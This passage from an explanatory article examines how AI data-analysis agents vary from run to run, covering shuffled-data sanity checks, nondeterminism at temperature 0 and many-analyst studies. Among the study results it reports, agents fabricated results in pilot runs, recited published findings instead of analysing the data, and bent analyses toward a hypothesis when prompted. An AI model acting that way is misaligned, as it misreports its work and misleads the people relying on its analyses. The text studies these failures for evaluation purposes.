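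The tests so far have used genes, number series and short stories. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for checking AI analysts on any table and any yes-or-no question. The central idea is to run the same analyst on null data, which has had the signal removed.

Shuffling a column of customers' spending is like writing each amount on a card, mixing the cards and dealing them out again. Average spending is still 202 and average age is still 40.8, but a customer's age no longer carries any information about what they spend. Shuffling each column separately removes every relationship between the columns of a table.

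The procedure has five steps:

1. The agent analyses the data and answers the question with a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).
2. The analyst repeats this under changes that ought not to affect the answer. There are five of them: adding irrelevant columns, replacing column names with labels like "feature1", swapping the column names around, and opening the question with a statement that the answer is yes, or that it is no. Twenty runs of each give 100 scores.
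3. The analyst shuffles every column and does it all again, which gives another 100 scores.
4. The Yes check tests whether the average score on the real data is above 50. A program draws 10,000 random samples of 100 scores from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and counts how many of the samples average 50 or less. The check passes if that share is below 5%.
5. The Overlap check compares the two sets of scores. The program smooths each set into a curve and calculates the area that lies under both curves.

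If f is the curve for the real data and g the curve for the shuffled data, that area is the overlap coefficient:

OVL = ∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx

It is 0 when the scores never coincide and 1 when the curves are identical. The researchers counted anything under 0.2 as a pass.

An agent that passes both checks answers yes consistently, and only when the data contain a signal. If it passes only the Yes check, its yes may not come from the data. Passing only the Overlap check suggests that the signal is too weak to support a yes, and failing both means that there is no support for one.

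One of the "harmless" changes, swapping the column names but not the column descriptions, may not be harmless. It makes the table contradict its documentation, which might confuse a careful person too. In a separate analysis, this change tended to disturb the agent's conclusions more than the others did. It can't have distorted the main results much, though, because the type of change accounted for only about 2.5% of the variation in scores.

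### Results on eleven datasets

Rewolinski and colleagues ran the procedure with GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on eleven published datasets.

| Question | Average score, shuffled data | Average score, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get better ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.019 | Both |
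| Do referees give darker-skinned footballers more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.069 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location decide contests between monkeys? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.540 | Neither |
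| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help dyslexic readers? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.681 | Neither |
| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.746 | Neither |
| Do culture and age affect whether children copy others? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.842 | Neither |

The results in the shuffled-data column are the most encouraging. On every dataset, the agent leaned towards no when there was nothing to find. The prompt included an instruction to answer "No" for relationships without consistent statistical significance. An analyst who runs the agent only once could still get a yes on any of the eleven questions, including the six that failed at least one check.

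On the schools question, the Overlap check revealed a problem that the average score does not show. The average was 55.8, higher than the 53.5 for mortgages, and both are significantly above 50. But the scores for schools varied widely from run to run (standard deviation 19.9), and many fell in the range that the agent used for shuffled data. Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that the agent's yes may not be based on the data. If the numbers are taken at face value, I would instead say that the check detected an unstable answer, because the agent seldom said yes to noise here but often said no to the real schools data.

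The result also depends on the chosen limit. The schools question would have passed with a limit of 0.3, and the mortgage question would have failed with a limit of 0.1. Both needed far more runs than the others to reach a stable verdict. For eight of the eleven datasets, a random selection of five to ten runs nearly always gave the same verdict as the full 100, but the mortgage verdict was not stable until close to 100 runs.

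Some runs produced a confident yes from shuffled data, and the researchers traced most of these to two mistakes. In one, the agent misread its own statistics. On the shuffled data about affairs, it reported p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which gave no evidence of a difference, but answered with a score of 80. In the other, it ran several tests and based its answer on the most favourable result. On the shuffled data about children copying others, age had no effect in any model, but one of the eight sites had a p-value of about 0.006. The agent answered with a score of 70, although a few small p-values are expected by chance when an analysis produces many.

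Confidence estimates did not expose these cases. A second agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repeats would give a higher score. Its estimates correlated with the other runs' results at 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data. In the gene experiment, too, stated confidence was least useful when the genes were random.

Shuffling is a weak test, because even a tiny effect can pass it in a large dataset. The researchers therefore tried a stricter baseline, in which the columns explained 1% of the variation in the outcome. Against this baseline, the red card and mortgage questions no longer passed both checks. A school that would have to pay for extra teachers might prefer the stricter baseline, since it needs to know whether the effect is large enough to justify the cost.

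In an earlier project, 29 teams of analysts had answered the red card question with the same data. Three data scientists rated the teams' reports on the agent's scale, and 76% of the reports scored above 50, compared with 86% of the agent's runs. The agent's scores clustered around 70 and 40, while the human scores were more evenly spread. People also disagreed about this hard question, but the teams never analysed shuffled data, so the comparison can't show whether they would have recognised noise better than the agent.

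The eleven datasets come from published research and may have been in the agent's training data. The main runs all used one agent, and 200 runs per question is a lot for everyday work.

### Shuffling before clustering

None of these experiments tested descriptions of clusters in a table, but the shuffling test is easy to apply to them. The shop could shuffle its age and spending columns, ask k-means for three clusters again, and have the model describe both sets of clusters with the same prompt. If the model also describes the shuffled customers as "loyal older shoppers" and "young bargain hunters", the confident tone of the original descriptions is not evidence that the groups are real. The prompt should allow the model to answer that the groups are not distinct. It should also include a measure of cluster quality for both the real and the shuffled data, since the model cannot judge cluster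 quality from averages.

Shuffling breaks the links between columns but leaves each column's own values unchanged, so a comparison with shuffled data can miss real clusters that show up within a single column. If the shop's customers were mostly students and pensioners, the ages would still fall into two groups after shuffling, and the algorithm would find them again. The clusters in the real data would then look no better than those in the shuffled data. Simulating data from a single bell-shaped distribution, as the depression researchers did, avoids this problem, but it can make a merely lopsided column look like evidence of clusters.

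## Why does the same request produce different answers?

Whether the data are real or shuffled, the model could describe the shop's clusters in many ways. The same prompt with the same table may produce a different cluster name tomorrow. Part of this variation is deliberate. The rest comes from how companies run the models and from changes the analyst may not notice.

### How a model picks a word

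At each step, a language model gives every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary a score. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Here s_i is the score of word i, T is the temperature, and the sum covers every candidate. A program then draws one word at random with these probabilities, which is called sampling.

Suppose a model can choose between only two names for cluster B, "Retired loyalists" with a score of 2 and "Older big spenders" with a score of 1. (A real model would build the name piece by piece.) At temperature 1, exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so the first name has a probability of 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. At temperature 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles both scores, which widens the gap.

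| Temperature | "Retired loyalists" | "Older big spenders" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the word with the highest score.

An early word choice affects everything after it, because the model predicts each word from all the words before it, including those it has written itself. After writing "Retired", the model is more likely to describe customers with free time on weekdays, while "Older" makes it more likely to go on to the age figures. One random draw can therefore determine which claims appear in the paragraph.

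Small chances of picking a less likely word also add up over a long text. If a text has 100 points where the model picks the most likely word with a probability of 99%, the chance that it does so every time is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

### Why temperature 0 is not enough

A model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature 0, which should remove chance. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested five models of the time, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They ran each set ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, the number that starts a random number generator. On some sets, the accuracy of the best and worst runs differed by up to 15 percentage points. Longer answers were less stable.

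The paper also reports gaps of about 70 points between "best possible" accuracy, which counts a question as right if any of the ten runs got it right, and "worst possible" accuracy, which counts it only if all ten did. No two runs differed in accuracy by that much.

The variation begins with rounding. Computers store these scores with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He had a computer add the same eight numbers in random orders and got 102 different totals.

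Rounding alone would give the same error every time if the numbers were always added in the same order. Horace He rejects the common explanation that the order changes because graphics processors do many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time, and the calculations that a model needs to produce text are repeatable in the same way.

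He traces the changes to other people's requests. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects how the server divides up the sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't see or control. The resulting differences are tiny and change the text only when two words have almost equal scores, but a long text has many such near-ties.

To measure the effect, He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. He got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When He replaced the calculations with versions that don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were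 the same.

Two observations by Atil and colleagues fit this explanation, although they could only guess at the cause at the time. Llama 3 8B gave identical results when they ran it on their own processors without the usual speed optimisations. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was also more stable than the standard model, perhaps because nobody else was sending requests to it.

The fix slows the server down. In a test on a smaller model, He's server took 26 seconds with the standard calculations and 42 seconds with an improved version of the new ones. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running models on one's own servers.

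Most analysts use a company's servers, where they can't make this change. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), "results will not be fully deterministic" at temperature 0. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also change a model's answers. The problem is worse for models that write out their reasoning first, since a rounding difference in an early word can lead to different reasoning and a different answer.

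### Settings that are missing or ignored

Some models no longer let users choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error if a request sets it to anything but the default. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) tested six models as AI analysts at four temperatures, but GPT-5-mini ran only at its default of 1. GPT-5.2 accepted a temperature only with its built-in reasoning switched off.

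A temperature setting can have no effect without causing an error, so an analyst could report a temperature of 0 that never applied. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a test that sent GPT-5.5 a temperature of 1.5 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. GPT-5.5 does not support the setting, but the request returned a normal answer. DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model states that setting the temperature causes no error and has no effect.

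Seeds are no more dependable. OpenAI's reference for programmers marks the seed setting as deprecated, meaning the company plans to drop it, and warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed". Cohere promises the same text for the same seed on its *predictable outputs* page, but adds that model updates may invalidate the seed.

### Changes in the data, the prompt and the model

Row order should not affect a summary of customers, but it can affect how a model groups them. Soroka, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*, had GPT-4.1 group up to 250 conversations from each of several collections by the user's goal. For each conversation, the model could reuse an earlier label or create a new one. Changing the order of the conversations changed the groups. This is unsurprising, since the first few conversations determine the labels available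 to the rest. If the shop's first comment is about a late parcel, the model might create the label "delivery" and later use it for complaints about a rude courier, instead of "staff".

A stable grouping can be useless. For example, GPT-4.1 put every conversation in an online shopping collection into one group, "Online Shopping and Purchase".

Soroka and colleagues' own method uses k-means to form the groups and a language model to describe and merge them. Repeated trials gave very similar groups, except for collections of coding and insurance conversations. The researchers think these two are hard to label because they allow several sensible groupings. Insurance conversations, for example, could be grouped by task or by type of business.

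Leaving the grouping to an algorithm does not remove chance either, because k-means usually starts from random centres. Take four customers:

| Customer | Age | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 100 |
| 4 | 60 | 110 |

With two clusters and starting centres at customers 1 and 3, k-means separates the young customers from the old. If it starts at customers 1 and 2, it separates those who spend 100 from those who spend 110, and stops there because every customer is already nearest to the centre of their own cluster. The second grouping is much worse, with squared distances that add up to 900 instead of 100. An analyst can avoid most bad results by running k-means from many random starts and keeping the grouping with the smallest total.

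Cluster numbers are arbitrary too, so cluster 0 in one run may be cluster 2 in the next even if the members are the same. If the shop saves the model's names by cluster number and later reruns the algorithm, a chart could label the youngest customers "Older big spenders".

The effect of prompt wording is harder to generalise about. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, asked both models 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times each. They then reworded every question in five ways to call for different styles of reasoning, such as working step by step or comparing possible explanations, and asked each version 30 times. The answers' similarity in meaning averaged 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5's answers seemed to vary less across the five versions than across repeats of a single question.

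That last result probably comes from the method. The researchers compared the repeated answers one by one, but for the reworded questions they averaged the 30 answers to each version and compared the averages, which removes most of the random variation. The scores also look higher than they would on the original scale of −1 to 1, where 0.93 becomes 0.86. Wording can matter in other tasks, as the added sentence did in the experiment with random number series.

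A model can change while its name stays the same. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI updated "chat-latest", a name that always points to the newest model in ChatGPT, so programs using that name began to get answers from a different model with no change to their code. A more specific name is safer, but *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the company's updates may prevent exact reproduction even when the model's identifier matches. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

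When the model also writes the analysis code, each run can prepare the data differently. Cui and Alexander's task used public appointment records from New Brunswick, Canada. The instructions were like those a manager might give a junior analyst, and they left some details open. The models' programs differed in how they ordered tied records, how they handled missing values and which files they included. These choices affected the regression.

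### Four levels of difference

Two interpretations can differ in their wording, the labels they give to groups, their figures or their conclusions. A manager can ignore differences in wording but not in conclusions, so a single "consistency score" is not much help.

| Level | Run 1 | Run 2 | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "B spends the most" | "The biggest spenders are in B" | Share of requests for which every run gives identical text |
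| Label | "Older big spenders" | "Retired loyalists" | Share of items that stay together, or share of runs with equivalent names |
| Figure | 61% of spending | 58% of spending | Share of runs that match the most common value after rounding |
| Conclusion | Spending rises with age | No clear link with age | Share of runs that reach the most common verdict |

**Wording.** Identical text is a very strict test of stability, because a model can change its wording and still choose the same answer. Atil and colleagues ran GPT-4o ten times on questions about joke versions of film and band names, and on college mathematics questions. It never gave identical text in all ten runs of any question in either set. It chose the same answer every time on 95.2% of the film and band name questions, but on only half of the mathematics questions.

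Word overlap is a looser measure. Two common versions, ROUGE and BLEU, count the words and short phrases that two texts share. They can overrate similarity, since "Spending is lower in C than in A" and "Spending is lower in A than in C" contain the same words but have opposite meanings. They can also underrate it, since "Older, high-spending customers" and "big spenders past middle age" share no words but describe much the same people. Comparing embeddings, as Dalla Pria and colleagues did, works better for the second pair but may still miss the difference in meaning in the first, for the reason given earlier about similarity scores and cluster descriptions.

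If the model also forms the groups, their names are a poor guide to whether two runs agree. Soroka and colleagues instead count how many items each group from one run shares with each group from the other. For example, the first run might put 40 comments under "delivery". If the second run puts all 40 under "shipping problems", only the name has changed. If it puts 22 under "shipping problems" and 18 under "staff", the grouping has changed too. The adjusted Rand index summarizes the comparison in one number.

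If the clusters are fixed and only their names vary, someone has to decide which names are equivalent. "Older big spenders" and "Retired loyalists" are not equivalent, because only the second refers to employment.

Cui and Alexander report the share of ten runs that match the most common output. With ten completed runs, the lowest possible score is 0.1, because one output matches itself even if all ten differ. The measure also treats all differences alike, so 61% against 60% counts the same as 61% against 16%. Reporting the range as well shows how large the differences are.

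**Conclusions.** For a regression, Cui and Alexander look at the slope and its t-statistic, which is the slope divided by its standard error. Analysts usually treat a t-statistic above about 2 or below about −2 as evidence of a relationship. The sign of the slope is not enough by itself, because two runs can give slopes with opposite signs and t-statistics close to zero, and both then support the conclusion that there is no clear relationship. It is better to sort the runs into three verdicts (positive, negative or no clear relationship) and count them, as the next section does for real analyses.

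### Repeatable answers can be wrong

The simplest way to make an answer repeat is caching, which means saving the first reply and showing it again whenever someone makes the same request. This ensures that the reviewer and the manager read the same text, and it allows a later audit. But a repeated answer can still be wrong, whether it repeats because of caching or a fixed seed.

In tests by Atil and colleagues on college mathematics, GPT-3.5 Turbo was more stable than GPT-4o but far less accurate. It gave the same answer in all ten runs for 89% of the questions and had a median accuracy of 38%, while GPT-4o did so for 50% of the questions and had a median accuracy of 69%. Across all the tasks, however, accurate models tended to be more stable, so stability is some evidence of quality.

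Setting the temperature to 0 can also hide other answers the model might have given. At temperature 1, the shop's model would call cluster B "Retired loyalists" in about 73% of runs and "Older big spenders" in the other 27%. An analyst who ran the request several times would probably see both names and might check whether the table has a column on employment. At temperature 0, the analyst would see only "Retired loyalists", which the table doesn't support.

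Temperature also distorts test scores. *GYROval* cites an example by Miller in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises a model's expected score on true-or-false questions from 2/3 to 3/4, although the model itself is unchanged. At temperature 0, the model always gives the answer it assigns the higher probability, even if the difference is small. Scores therefore rise if those answers are mostly right and fall if they are mostly wrong.

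Some researchers treat disagreement between runs as a sign of possible error, a method covered in the section on checks by language models. It works only if the runs can differ, so it would fail with caching, a fixed seed or a temperature of 0.

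## How much do conclusions change from run to run?

In February 2026, Cui and Alexander used the New Brunswick appointment records to measure how much an AI analyst's conclusions change from run to run. Their instructions specified almost all of the statistical analysis. The models had to combine 12 yearly files, mark each reappointment, calculate the reappointment rate for every organisation and year, regress that rate on the number of appointments, and draw a chart. Differences in the regression results therefore had to come mainly from how the models prepared the data.

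They asked either for a single program that did all five steps, in one prompt, or for five programs in turn. Each of the six models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini Flash 3 and Gemini Pro 3) attempted both versions ten times at each of the four temperatures, for a total of 480 attempts.

### Small choices in preparing the data

Nearly all the finished programs produced tables with the right columns and plausible values. Their contents matched a human analyst's tables least often at the second and third steps, where the programs mark and count reappointments.

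One cause was the order of the records. A record counts as a reappointment if the same person has already appeared in the same position and organisation. Suppose someone was appointed to the same position on a health board in 2015 and again in 2018. A program that sorts the records by year marks the 2018 record as the reappointment. A program that orders them differently may mark the 2015 record instead, which raises the reappointment rate for the wrong year.

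Missing values were another cause. About 56 of the 3,718 records name no organisation, and a program can drop them or treat them as a separate group. The regression has only about 200 points (roughly 17 organisations a year for 12 years), and each counts equally however few appointments it represents, so an extra group in some years could shift the slope. Some models also left out whole files or read the years differently.

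The resulting slopes differed in size and even in sign. They fell into clusters, which suggests that the runs used a few distinct ways of analyzing the data. Most t-statistics were close to zero, as in the human analysis. Every run with five separate programs gave a t-statistic between −2 and 2, and only a few of the single-program settings gave one outside that range. Most runs whose slopes differed in sign would therefore have led to the same conclusion, that there was no clear relationship.

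This result is fairly reassuring, but consistent conclusions were easy to reach because the data apparently contained no relationship to find. If the human analyst's t-statistic had been 2.1, the same small shifts could have changed the conclusion in many runs. The models also wrote their code without running it or correcting mistakes, so some attempts crashed, though a crash is unlikely to be mistaken for a finding. Gemini Flash 3 completed every attempt that used one program but none that used five, because its second program handled a file path wrongly each time.

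### A score that mixes crashes with wrong answers

The hundred-run test by Ni and colleagues combines the two problems in one number. GPT-4o answered 41 questions at temperature 1, and each answer received a score from 0 to 3. An answer earned one point for finishing, one for matching the answer key, and up to one for code that worked in a different environment, with half a point for code that did not run. The instability score is the standard deviation of these scores over N runs:

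instability = √( Σ (score − mean score)² / N )

They then rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Scores between 0 and 3 can have a standard deviation of at most 1.5, which happens when half are 0 and half are 3. If they divide by 1.5, the published values translate as follows for runs that either succeed completely or score nothing.

| Type of question | Instability | Runs per 100 in the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
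| Data preparation, medium | 0.66 | 12 |
| Data preparation, hard | 0.81 | 21 |
| Charts, medium | 0.99 | 43 |
| Regression and classification, hard | 1.00 | 50 |

The scale rises steeply at first. Ni and colleagues treat a value above 0.3 as significant, and three complete failures in 100 runs would reach that level.

They describe a single run on the last two types of question as close to a coin toss. That may fairly describe whether a user gets a usable answer, but it does not mean that the conclusion flips half the time. A run that finishes with a wrong answer still scores at least 1, so instability could not exceed 0.67 if every run finished. Values near 1 require many unfinished runs. Each value also covers a whole category of questions. If the calculation pooled runs across questions, a question that GPT-4o always got right and one that it always failed would look unstable together,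 although neither answer ever changed.

Each skill was marked separately. On a question asking for a regression of professors' ratings on their looks, 99% of runs interpreted the coefficient correctly but 51% left out the p-value, so whether the reader learned how strong the evidence was depended on the run. On a hypothesis test, every run chose the right test, 72% got the figures right and 82% interpreted the result correctly, so at least 10% correctly interpreted wrong figures.

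The tests ran from March to June 2025 on GPT-4o and three smaller OpenAI models. All four have long been superseded, and Ni and colleagues do not claim that newer models are as unstable.

### One definition, opposite trends

Newer models rarely crash on such tasks, but they still have to decide what a question means. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6, the same stock market records. These covered every trade and price quote for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index from 2015 to 2024. Each agent worked alone and estimated the yearly change in six features of the market. (In trial runs without strict isolation, agents found and copied each other's work.)

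The table shows the range that contained the middle half of the estimates, before and after grouping agents by the choice that best explained their disagreement.

| Feature of the market | Median change per year | Middle half of all agents spans | Middle half spans among agents making the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of trading | +5.8% | 10.7 points | 0.1 to 0.25 points |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | −6.2% | 0.4 points | 0.003 to 0.1 points |
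| Efficiency (how unpredictable prices are) | −0.1% | 2.4 points | 1.5 to 2.7 points |

For volume, that choice was whether to count dollars or shares, and it accounted for 95% of the variance. Agents that counted dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both results are right, because dollar volume is the number of shares times their price and can grow while fewer shares change hands. An interpretation that reports only that "trading grew" or "trading fell" leaves out the reason for the difference.

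Different models also tended to choose different measures. To measure efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which measures how well one price change predicts the next, while all the Opus agents used the variance ratio. As a check, Gao and Xiao ran 35 agents on OpenAI's Codex, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. The spread for volume fell from 10.7 points to 1.7. Someone who ran only Codex would have seen a stable answer without learning that the other definition of volume reverses it. Agreement between runs of one model may show only that the model usually makes the same choice.

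After reading written reviews from other agents, 42% of agents changed a measure, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. Gao and Xiao then showed them the five top-rated reports. Among agents counting dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those counting shares switched to dollars. The agents seem to have copied the examples without working out which measure suited the question.

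### Telling the analyst what to find

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) specified exactly which quantity to estimate, which removed the most obvious source of disagreement. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to run 4,946 analyses on three datasets: the red-card records, an experiment on whether AI tools slow programmers down, and an American election survey on television news and political views. On the survey, even runs that passed the quality check differed in the direction of the effect they found.

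Some pilot runs produced confident reports whose results were entirely invented. Others repeated the published red-card findings from training data without analysing the file. In the main study, a second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore read the full transcript of every run, including the code and its output, and judged whether the report matched the work. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the analyst's persona, the attitude set by the prompt. One prompt was neutral, one said the hypothesis was probably false, and one said it was true. The fourth told the analyst to search widely for the strongest defensible support. The fifth added, in capitals, that the goal was to maximise the evidence and that the user did not care how. The table shows the percentage of runs that the auditor rejected.

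| Model | Sceptical | Neutral | Enthusiastic | Told to seek support | Told to maximise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |

The overall pass rate of 67% therefore includes many runs in which the model was told to stretch the evidence. With the neutral prompt, 77% passed. The auditor is a weak point, since it was the same model as the analyst whose reports it rejected least often. It also sometimes missed reports that said the hypothesis was supported when the estimate pointed the other way. These made up under 1% of analyses, and a simple program corrected them.

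The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the most insistent persona than with the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the election survey and 66 on the programming experiment. Removing the rejected runs narrowed these gaps but did not close them. The gaps are large, but they measure compliance with an improper request. The difference between the sceptical and enthusiastic personas was modest, and that comparison is closer to the case of a manager who only mentions what they expect to find.

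A stated belief can bias results more when the analyst tries more models. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short paragraph of opinion and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, seeing the results of earlier rounds, and then chose one of the 100 to report. When asked whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, agents with pro-immigration personas tended to report positive effects and those with anti-immigration personas negative ones. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round, but the gap grew as the agents fitted more models and widened again when they chose what to report.

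In one case from the logs, two agents with opposite personas found almost the same small negative association. One interpreted it as evidence that immigration lowers support. The other added controls because differences between countries might be distorting it. Adding controls is reasonable, but an agent that does so only when a result contradicts its persona will drift towards that persona's view. A smaller gap between the personas remained even after the researchers shuffled the immigration data.

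An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of these 160 reports (86%). Human experts also rated a sample of 40, and for 31 of these, most of them agreed. The reviewers read a summary of the final analysis, much as readers of a published article do, so they could not see the 99 models the agent had left out.

### Decisions that a fixed checklist misses

To explain why runs differ, researchers usually first draw up a list of decisions (which variables to control for, which regression to use) and then record what each run did. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) instead builds the list from the code. It uses language models to split each program into separate decisions, merge those that do the same thing, and group the alternatives into "forks". Each fork is a set of incompatible answers to one question. If one competent analyst could do two things in the same program, they belong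 to different forks.

They applied it to 204 of the red-card analyses by Bertran and colleagues' AI analysts and to code from 19 human teams. They found 317 forks, most of which came up in few analyses. Only 17 were both common and seriously contested. The checklist that Bertran and colleagues had used lacked 60% of the most frequent decisions, including several that came up in over half of the analyses. It also left a third of the decisions extracted from the runs without a category.

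The decision most closely linked to the verdict was how to calculate standard errors, which determine whether an effect counts as significant. Other closely linked decisions were also technical, such as what to do with players who had no skin-tone rating. A manager would be unlikely to ask about either. But a model using the known decisions predicted only about 29% of the variation in verdicts between runs, and because some decisions tend to occur together, it is hard to tell which one mattered.

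Someone reading only the reports would miss some of this. About 64% of the decisions in the AI analysts' code were recoverable from the text alone, compared with 53% for the human teams. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared only in the code, although this share roughly doubled when Balaji and colleagues switched the reader from one Claude model to another.

The system's own output varies from run to run, with identical input producing between about 281 and 317 forks. The common decisions are more stable, since all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached in one build reappeared in a second. The count of 317 is therefore best read as approximate, while the finding about missing common decisions is more reliable.

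### Human analysts disagree too

Human analysts also reach different conclusions from the same data, which is one defence of AI analysts. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts between them, the same records of 146,028 pairings of a footballer and a referee. Twenty teams found that players with dark skin were significantly more likely to get red cards, and nine did not. The odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31.

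The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Their expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their work did not explain the spread in their results. Beliefs did matter in the human study of immigration on which Miao and colleagues based their work, where the conclusions of 42 teams with opposing views leaned towards those views. The AI personas reproduced 72% of the gap between the opposing teams' estimates.

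Part of the disagreement over red cards probably arose because the question was open to interpretation. *One data set, many analysts*, a commentary on such projects, points out that the question doesn't specify which players to consider or whether to adjust for league, position or the referee's experience. A team that compares raw rates and one that compares players in the same position are answering different questions, and both may be right. A test by Bertran and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave AI analysts the documented method of one of the 29 teams and let them depart from it where they saw reason to. The new estimates clustered around the team's original estimate.

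The comparison with people is therefore fair where the data allow several reasonable analyses. But it only partly excuses AI analysts, because readers of the human study can see that its 29 teams disagreed, whereas the user of an AI analyst normally sees one report and may assume that the same tool would give the same answer tomorrow. The human study also can't show that AI analysts make no more errors than people do, since its teams never went through an audit like the one that rejected a third of the AI runs.

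### Defensible variation and error

When two runs disagree, it helps to find the decision on which they differed and ask whether a careful analyst could defend both options.

| Difference between runs | Type | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Trading volume in dollars or in shares | Defensible | Each measures something real |
| Records with no organisation kept or dropped | Defensible | The instructions do not settle it |
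| Red-card rates with or without adjustment for position | Defensible | They answer different questions |
| One of the 12 yearly files left out | Error | The task was to combine them all |
| Hypothesis "supported" by an estimate in the wrong direction | Error | The text contradicts the result |
| Results that no code produced | Error | There is nothing behind the figures |

An analyst should correct errors and rerun the analysis, but report defensible differences between runs, because correcting those would mean choosing a conclusion. A majority vote doesn't distinguish errors from defensible differences. If eight of ten runs leave out the same file, the majority is wrong, and if 34 of 35 agents count shares, the vote hides a legitimate alternative.

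The line between valid and invalid analysis choices is often unclear. In a later stage of their study, Gao and Xiao had an agent list every alternative way to carry out the analyses in ten published papers. A second agent rated the 1,857 options before anyone saw the results. It called 952 valid, 281 invalid and 624, about a third, questionable. These choices can greatly affect the conclusion. In one paper, the published conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the paper's definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used another definition.

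### What cheap repetition adds

The red-card project took 20 months. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents completed three rounds in about 25 hours for $1,558, and each run by Miao and colleagues took 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. That is fast and cheap enough for someone to repeat an analysis until it gives the answer they want.

If only one run in five supports a claim, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs supports it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The ten runs would cost about $17. Someone could then publish the favourable run with its code, and everything in the report could be reproducible and correct. An analyst acting in good faith selects results in the same way if they rerun the request because the first answer looked odd and stop when an answer looks right.

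The same low price makes it possible to show all the results. Miao and colleagues propose a measure for this, the m-value, which places a reported result among the other analyses that someone could reasonably have run:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

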